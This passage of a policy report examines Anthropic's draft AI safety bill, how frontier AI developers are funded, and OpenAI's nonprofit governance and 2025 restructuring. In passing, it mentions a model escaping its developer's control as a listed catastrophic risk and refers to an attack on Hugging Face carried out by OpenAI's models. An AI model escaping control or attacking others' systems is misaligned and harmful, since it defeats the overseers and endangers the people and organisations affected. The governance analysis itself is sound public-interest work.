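| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody, under this law | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Before Congress | The US commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured |

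Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that this leaves out harms such as fraud. The draft also leaves out the automation of AI research, which Anthropic's June paper had listed as a fourth danger. If officials expected the faulty model to help attackers kill 40 hospital patients and do $900 million of damage, they could not use the bill to block it.

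In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who had read the draft bill. Nathan Calvin thought it would protect the public less than existing law does. States could no longer suspend a dangerous model, and the federal government would have to show that no alternative would prevent a catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, observed that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June proposals, so by the company's own standard it should not have overridden state law.

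Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He liked its provisions on auditors' access to information but was surprised that auditors would not need a licence. The developers would pay the auditors, so auditors could compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audit. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, criticised the bill from the other direction, saying it would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

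Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft took its thresholds from California law. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement. He promised to rewrite the provisions on state law, reconsider the thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators.

Bullock also offered the best defence of the weak blocking power, which is that a president who disliked a company could easily abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this after the June suspension. But that worry cannot explain why auditors should need no licence, or why states should lose powers of their own. Those provisions make things easier for developers, and commercial interest explains them better than fear of the president does.

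The draft supports only a modest version of the claim that legal form and law work together. Anthropic, a mission-bound developer, asked for binding rules, including some that would restrict its own conduct, but they were weaker than those legislators had already proposed. It may also have delayed other rules. Punchbowl News reported, according to Newsquawk, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on advanced AI on hold. Mother Jones found that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its views on the details matter.

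By December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says she may proceed without Obernolte. Her party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which should make her less dependent on the developers' support.

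## Whether advanced AI can be paid for without profit-seeking investors

A developer restrained by law still has to pay for its computers. Most frontier developers have investors because their founders decided that donations could never cover the cost. OpenAI is the best test of that belief, since it relied on donations for more than three years before it turned to investors.

### From donations to ordinary shares

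When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its backers had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" over the next few years. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them to announce a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released after Musk sued it.

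Donors eventually gave $137 million in cash according to OpenAI (2024), or slightly less by other counts. Less than $45 million of it came from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave computing credits and discounts worth at least $102 million, bringing the total to roughly a quarter of the pledge.

A dispute with Musk explains part of the shortfall. According to OpenAI, its founders calculated in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and they began discussing a for-profit company with him. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld funding during the talks. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn founder, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. But even the full billion dollars would have lasted less than a year at the rate the founders expected to spend.

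In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). If a $1 million investment would otherwise have returned $250 million, the investor would receive $100 million and the nonprofit the other $150 million. The investors' paperwork opened with big purple boxes warning them that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

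A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on a vast scale. The first round raised over $100 million, so its investors could have received more than $10 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft's $1 billion came outside the first round, so accounts that give Microsoft the same 100-fold cap are probably mistaken. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". The post also cites reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of five times the investment would double in about four years and exceed 30 times the investment in ten.

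OpenAI raised more than $10 billion, most of it from Microsoft, on terms that capped investors' profits, so a developer could reach the frontier without promising anyone unlimited profit. It still needed more money, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

That October investors put in another $6.6 billion, which they could ask to have back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) had reported before the deal that the valuation also depended on removing the profit cap. OpenAI's nonprofit board still had the legal right to keep the cap, but refusing the changes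 would have put the company at risk, because it was losing $5 billion a year and would have struggled to repay $6.6 billion.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later, according to The Conversation. OpenAI had argued that investors at this scale "need conventional equity". Ordinary shares evidently attracted money, but nobody offered SoftBank the same deal with capped returns, so we can't know whether it would have refused.

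### The bill in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) correctly called Microsoft's first billion "petty cash". The table shows the finances of the two leading mission-bound developers in late 2026. OpenAI's figures come from two Hindustan Times articles, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* and *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, and from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's come from *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (Observer, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

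| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest funding (November) | About $11 billion, of a possible $20 billion | $81.3 billion share sale, of which $79.4 billion went to the company |
| Revenue | $50 billion a year, at November's rate | $17 billion in the third quarter |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Spending commitments | About $750 billion, for computing | About $895 billion, nearly all for computing |

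OpenAI's operating loss came to nearly $150 million a day, more in one day than its donors ever gave in cash. It had already raised $122 billion in March 2026. Investors will provide only so much, however. OpenAI first sought $30 billion or more in its latest round, then lowered its target when AI stocks fell.

Anthropic is much closer to covering its own costs. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from accounting charges, mainly because its rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) more valuable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the operating loss for the same period at $693 million.

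Nonprofit and public developers work with far less money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years, about $30 million a year, to build open models for science. The Swiss grant behind Apertus was smaller, not counting the project's time on a public supercomputer. The increase reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* implies that Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, a rate at which a year of Ai2's grant would cover about eleven hours.

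### The cost of catching up

Those sums are what it costs to stay in the lead. Matching the leading models of a year ago should cost much less, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

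Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on the computing for one training run. The cost of matching the result would halve every eight months, so a follower could do it a year later for about $350 million, or between $190 million and $550 million across the plausible range of halving times. After two years the cost would be $125 million. A developer with $30 million to spend would have to wait almost three and a half years.

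The real cost would be higher. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the later stages of training that now account for much of a model's ability. It also assumes that the follower knows the improved methods, many of which leading developers keep secret. But cheaper chips and studying models that others have published would help the follower.

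The price of using a model falls faster than the cost of training one because developers can serve customers with smaller models and competition forces them to charge less. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A hospital therefore pays less for each summary of a patient's records, but a nonprofit that wants to build its own model still has to pay for training.

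The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leaders, but companies such as Moonshot paid to develop them. Apertus matched a 14-month-old Meta model that was not the largest in its family. A nonprofit with a few hundred million dollars a year could plausibly stay about a year behind the frontier, but none has done so yet.

### What each funder gets

Philanthropists may soon have enough money to support a developer of advanced AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged stock worth $112 billion at the listing price. With staff pledges, company matches and Anthropic's own fund, the total could reach $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so that total could support a developer of its size for more than two years without any revenue. Fortune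 (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation pledged in March to grant $1 billion over a year, which would cover about five days of such expenses.

But most of the $156 billion is Anthropic stock. It is worth that much only because investors expect the company to make enormous profits, and it would lose value if the company slowed down. Donors can also exert pressure without having votes, as Musk did when he withheld his money.

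A government could fund a frontier developer if its legislature were willing to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. The developer would then depend on whoever controlled the budget and might lose its funding after an election.

Lenders have no votes either, but they must be repaid on schedule whether or not a model is safe to sell. In one arrangement, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. A nonprofit could rent chips in the same way, but lenders would want to see enough revenue to cover the rent. If the nonprofit then delayed a faulty model for three months, it would lose the sales and still owe the rent.

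Investors seem more willing to give up votes than profits. In 2024, OpenAI's investors insisted on removing the cap on their profits. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation. Five months later, the company sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, even though the founders kept most of the general votes. Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock that generally has no vote.

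Large investors can gain influence through the terms of their contracts. Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but made $35 billion of it conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). This gives OpenAI's managers a strong reason to hurry, even if the charity that controls the company would prefer that they didn't.

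Revenue gives outsiders the least formal control of any funding source, and nonprofits can earn it too. Anthropic's sales covered about 97% of its operating expenses in the third quarter, but they also made it dependent on a few companies. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, and 48% of its first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent computers to Anthropic and sell competing models.

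A developer also has to cover its losses until its sales catch up with its costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That is nearly 60 times the cash OpenAI raised from donors. Profit-seeking investors paid for these losses, which would be the hardest cost for a nonprofit to cover. A nonprofit would also have to hire researchers without offering them stock, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for creating its capped-profit company.

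### Whether a public-minded developer has to lead

A public-minded developer needs these sums only if it has to be at the frontier. OpenAI argued in December 2024 that its pursuit of leadership inspires other organisations to advance the mission too, and pointed to the lively competition from commercial and open models. But competition is also the usual reason developers give for not slowing down. In at least one case, leading the field did not let Anthropic slow it down. Dario Amodei has called on the whole field to release new capabilities more slowly, yet Reuters noted in September 2026 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only a week earlier.

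The cost of leading also changes what a developer does. In 2019 OpenAI planned to focus on new technology and leave commercial products for later. Brockman told Fortune that the company would not license any technology if doing so went against its mission. By 2020 it needed to show investors that it could earn revenue, so it built a product. OpenAI says this taught it how much safety in the real world differs from what it had expected in the laboratory, which is a benefit. The product also gave the company customers to keep and sales targets to meet.

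Many useful jobs don't require owning a frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the newest models without training any of its own, and LawZero hopes to supply a guardrail for models that others build. Both need frontier companies to cooperate, so a law that guaranteed outside testers access to the newest models would weaken the case for spending billions on a nonprofit competitor.

Testers, however, cannot hold back a dangerous model unless the law gives them that power. A public-minded developer at the frontier can hold back its own dangerous model, though rivals may release something similar a few months later. The delay could still be valuable if the developer used it to tell hospitals which weaknesses to fix.

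## What happened to nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI is the main test of whether a mission lock works under pressure, because its nonprofit board once publicly used its power against management. The board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. A year later, the company's leaders proposed ending nonprofit control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and the nonprofit has had a narrower form of control since October 2025.

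### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and to remove him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example.

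The board did not legally need anyone's permission to act. A majority of directors could remove the others, the nonprofit controlled the company, and investors had agreed in writing that the mission came first. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The events of the next few days suggest that Microsoft could still help steer OpenAI, although The Conversation took its lack of a seat to mean that it could not.

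Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and held a licence to its technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

The staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An engineer who expected to sell $2 million worth would have lost the sale if the company had fallen apart, and bringing Altman back was the surest way to prevent that. Many employees also admired Altman and had heard no good reason for his removal.

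The board's duty to the mission then became a reason to give in. If the directors had held out, they would have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no staff, while the researchers moved to Microsoft, a company with no charity above it. A director who cared only about humanity could reasonably have thought this worse than reinstating Altman. The board agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts.

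The board had little public support either, and this was largely its own fault. It told Microsoft about Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand and never properly explained the decision to staff. Emmett Shear, whom it hired as chief executive that Sunday, said the dismissal was not over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and found in March 2024 that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

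The dismissal is therefore a poor test of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model and could explain why. Directors with alarming test results might have kept some senior researchers on their side, but they would still have faced the pending share sale and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers. Ordinary company boards can also lose to a staff revolt, so this weakness is not unique to nonprofits. It affects, to some degree, any developer whose employees own valuable shares and whose investors supply its computers, including Anthropic.

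### The first plan and its reversal

On October 9, 2024, a few days after OpenAI's refundable $6.6 billion funding round, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the company's intentions. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control that December.

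Opposition came from the signatories of the *Not for Private Gain* letter and from Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that grew to more than 60 charities, civil rights groups and labour organisations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes the precedent the coalition was defending. In the 1990s, regulators required Californian health insurers that gave up nonprofit status to transfer their charitable wealth to foundations the companies did not run.

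On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office says that she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, prompted the change. But in a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it had complied with the law throughout and that many of its critics' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". OpenAI did not concede that the law required the change, and no judge had to decide whether it did.

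Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors under the new plan. The existing arrangement required directors to put the mission above everything else, but the law on public benefit corporations would not. OpenAI and the two attorneys general negotiated for another five months.

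Meanwhile OpenAI, which was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, served subpoenas on several nonprofits that opposed it. It sought their internal messages about funding and organising, and any sign of ties to Musk. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether the owner of a competitor was behind its critics. The nonprofits took the subpoenas as intimidation, and even Robert Ross, who had served on an advisory commission that OpenAI convened, called them "distressing", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

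### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California on October 27, 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The table compares the final arrangement with the two alternatives.

| | Before October 2025 | First plan (December 2024) | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit's board ran the company itself | Stockholders | The OpenAI Foundation |
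| What governs safety decisions | The mission | A balance of three interests | The mission |
| What governs other decisions | The mission | A balance of three interests | A balance of three interests |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Profits above the investors' caps | Shares, in an amount still to be settled | About 26% of the shares, with a right to more |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's right to choose the company's directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and not from its 26% stake. The Conversation confused ownership with votes when it argued that by keeping only 26% of the stock, the Foundation had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The Foundation's real loss is that its mission, which used to come first in every decision the company made, now has to come first only in decisions about safety and security (third row of the table).

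As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that can vote for directors. The California Attorney General's memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to ever give up the stock. The board must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, which gives officials time to go to court but no veto.

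The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that others may remove directors too. The Foundation would choose the replacements, which limits how much this matters.

**Safety.** Directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. A contract between the Foundation and the company sets out this right. OpenAI has not published the contract or said what it counts as a safety issue.

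Much could depend on what counts as a safety decision. Suppose the company wants to halve the number of engineers who test its models and spend the savings on computers. If this is a safety decision, the directors must ignore the stockholders' returns and the committee's approval is required, but if it is a budget decision, the directors may weigh those returns and the committee may never hear of it. The committee could still stop a faulty model that endangers hospitals, but with half the testers gone, it might not learn about the fault.

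The mission is also open to interpretation. Directors who are not allowed to consider the cost of a delay can still argue that humanity will benefit from having the model three months sooner, and people who run an AI company tend to believe such arguments sincerely.

The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The safety committee could therefore probably get its own testers if that board asked for them. The memorandum also requires a majority of independent directors at the company, though the company's board judges who is independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

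In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the deal, Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Not For Private Gain called it a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Both assessments are defensible. On paper, no other frontier developer has a committee that can halt a release and must disregard profit when deciding, but OpenAI's nonprofit originally had more control than the deal left it.

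### Who sits on the two boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. In July OpenAI added two banking and finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In a review of the first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) observed that both executives run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who is not on the company's board. That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

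These nine people approve the company's strategy and then, as directors of the charity, judge whether the company is pursuing it safely. One advantage of the overlap is that they know the business, while a separate board would depend even more on what managers chose to tell it. But directors who have already approved a launch date and a sales forecast will find it harder to see why the launch should wait.

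Christiano is as independent a choice as the critics could have expected. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later tested frontier models for the US government. When appointed, he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He remains a senior technical adviser to the government, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of the government's model evaluations and its work on OpenAI.

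*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that appeared a year after the deal, suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That may be so, but his powers are the same either way. He has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and more influence on its smaller safety committee. When the committee took its present form in September 2024, its members were Zico Kolter and three directors who also sat on the company's board: D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. If all four are still members, two of the committee's five members, Kolter and Christiano, now serve only the Foundation, and they need one more vote to halt a model.

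The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that nonprofit control at OpenAI has some effect, but the public does not know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what OpenAI lost by waiting. If the committee waited a week for a missing test result, it was doing its job, but that would be little evidence of whether it would hold back a finished model for three months while a competitor took OpenAI's customers.

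A committee of part-time directors can halt only what it knows about. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, Taylor said that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question makes his answer less damning than the campaign suggests, but the answer still fits poorly with an agreement that makes a committee of the charity responsible for overseeing safety throughout OpenAI. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand.

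The company also has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026. The campaign asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose the committee's staff and budget, the contract that sets out its powers, and the occasions when it has used them. OpenAI could disclose all of this without revealing how its models work.

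### Charges against the company

*OpenAI Report Card* makes three other charges, and they are not equally good.

OpenAI's nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return. The Conversation found that on its returns for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

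This was not a new mission. OpenAI's Charter has used nearly the same words since 2018, and a longer passage in the same tax return still mentions AI that "safely benefits humanity". The binding text is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum did not change. Jennings's office says that mission includes developing the technology safely. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, lists the company as complying with its promise to keep the mission unchanged.

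The Conversation warned that directors would be hard to hold to account for safety if the mission did not mention it. The special rule for safety decisions addresses much of that concern. The deletion of the words about financial return is more revealing, because those words no longer described a company whose directors may weigh stockholders' returns in most decisions.

The second charge in *OpenAI Report Card* is that OpenAI has closed four safety teams since the restructuring. Elsewhere the report gives the period as about two years, which is correct. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, a year before the restructuring. The nonprofit had full control when both teams closed. Only the Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams closed after the restructuring.

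OpenAI said in 2024 that it was spreading the Superalignment team's work across its research groups, and described the end of Mission Alignment as routine reorganisation. A company can close a team and keep doing its work, so the number of closures is weak evidence about safety. But each closure removes a group whose leader could have warned the safety committee of problems.

The third charge concerns conflicts of interest, and it is the most serious. *OpenAI Report Card* cites documents from the Musk trial about companies that do business with OpenAI:

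- Cerebras, a chipmaker, won a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in it.
- Helion Energy, in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion, has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity.
- Sierra, a software company that Taylor runs, is one of OpenAI's business partners.

A director can profit despite the nondistribution constraint if a company that the charity controls buys from a business that the director partly owns. If a director owned 2% of a supplier that earned $1 billion in profit from its contract with OpenAI, the director's share would be $20 million. That share would be smaller if OpenAI slowed down and bought fewer chips. Owning part of a supplier doesn't prove that OpenAI paid too much or that the owner took part in the decision to buy.

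Under the memorandum, OpenAI must have policies on conflicts of interest and committees of independent directors for audit, pay and nominations. Those would be the right safeguards, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who sat on them. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board passes a test of independence based only on employment. A stricter test would also treat directors as not independent if they own shares in OpenAI's suppliers or run companies that buy from it.

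### Whether a rich charity makes up for weaker control

OpenAI's case for the new arrangement is partly financial. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argued that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth, and that the Foundation will spend the money on charitable work. The nonprofit had been wealthy only in theory, and its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after most of the work had moved to the new company, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it reported one employee, $4,433 in donations and $7.6 million in grants.

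The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth roughly $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more stock, EconoTimes reports. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Since making its $1 billion pledge in March 2026, it has announced:

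- $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, the first grants in that programme, as Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, records;
- $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026);
- $9.5 million to complete an earlier $50 million fund for community groups, and another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

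These come to about $410 million. In August the Foundation said it was "well on our way" to the full billion.

American law requires most large foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, for reasons the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. A new organisation would struggle to spend $8 billion well in its first year, and most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares of a single company. But its slow start is more surprising given OpenAI's own forecasts. Altman said in 2026 that he expected an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and if he believes that, he should expect grants made now to be worth far more than grants made in 2035.

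The Foundation's board oversees the company and also has the final say over how the charity uses this money. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, formerly an OpenAI vice president, runs the one for civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on disease, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants. In September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive.

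Some of the foundation's spending could reduce the dangers from OpenAI's models. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor lists biosecurity, independent testing of AI models and research on preventing safety failures among the foundation's aims. A few billion dollars for replacing old hospital software would protect patients from every developer's models, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can stop only OpenAI's. Spending may well do more good against harms of that kind than control of the company does.

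It is a poor substitute in other cases. No grant can stop the release of a faulty model, and the Foundation's wealth gives it a reason to let the release go ahead. If a three-month delay reduced the value of OpenAI's shares by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it has promised to give away in a year. A director who wanted to cure Alzheimer's would therefore have a charitable motive for releasing the model. The rule on safety decisions excludes stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder, so the director ought to ignore the loss. But the director could also argue that losing the research would harm the mission, and the memorandum doesn't settle which view is right.

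The charity's money can also end up serving the company. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". The Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a scheme to help American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying from company funds, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their stock, without saying whether its own share would come from the Foundation. If it did, the charity would give up almost a fifth of its original stake for a political bargain that benefits every stockholder.

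Some evidence points the other way. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, has stayed in the coalition that campaigns against OpenAI's arrangements after receiving $450,000 from the Foundation. The grant put no unusual limits on its advocacy.

Other charities have kept wealth, control or both on better terms. When the insurer Health Net gave up nonprofit status in 1992, California regulators had it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit, owns The Philadelphia Inquirer outright. Some observers compare OpenAI's charity with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent, but in November 2025 its chair also became chair of the drug company, after the foundation had forced out most of the company's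 directors. The foundation successfully used its votes because it wanted the business to perform better, whereas OpenAI's Foundation would have to use its votes to make the business earn less.

### How far the case extends

OpenAI could not easily drop its nonprofit's control in 2025, because the nonprofit was a charity that two state officials had a duty to protect. By contrast, xAI was able to give up its status as a benefit corporation without the public finding out for more than a year. But OpenAI was also famous, very valuable and criticised by Nobel laureates and dozens of organisations. Officials with small budgets might not have spent a year on a charity that few people had heard of.

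Nobody can tell from OpenAI's record how much difference the nonprofit made without knowing how the company would have behaved otherwise. The two safety teams closed in 2024, when the board had full legal control, while the delays that Kolter described came from a committee that OpenAI set up only that year. The quality of the directors, and whether they have their own staff and information, may therefore matter more than the change from the old arrangement to the new one.

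The next change will probably be a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's right to appoint directors should survive the listing, unless the Foundation's board gives up its special shares. But investors would reprice OpenAI's shares within hours of every delay, and employees could see each day how much money the committee's caution had cost them.

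## Who can enforce a developer's mission, and what precedent has been set

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its control of the company because two attorneys general had the authority to insist on it. Few missions have an official who can enforce them. Suppose a developer with a public mission releases a faulty model, and attackers use it to shut down a dozen hospitals. The hospitals might sue for their own losses, but they could not sue the developer for betraying its mission, because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. People who do have standing, or some other way to put pressure on a developer, often have good reasons not to use it.

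### Who can act, and why they may not

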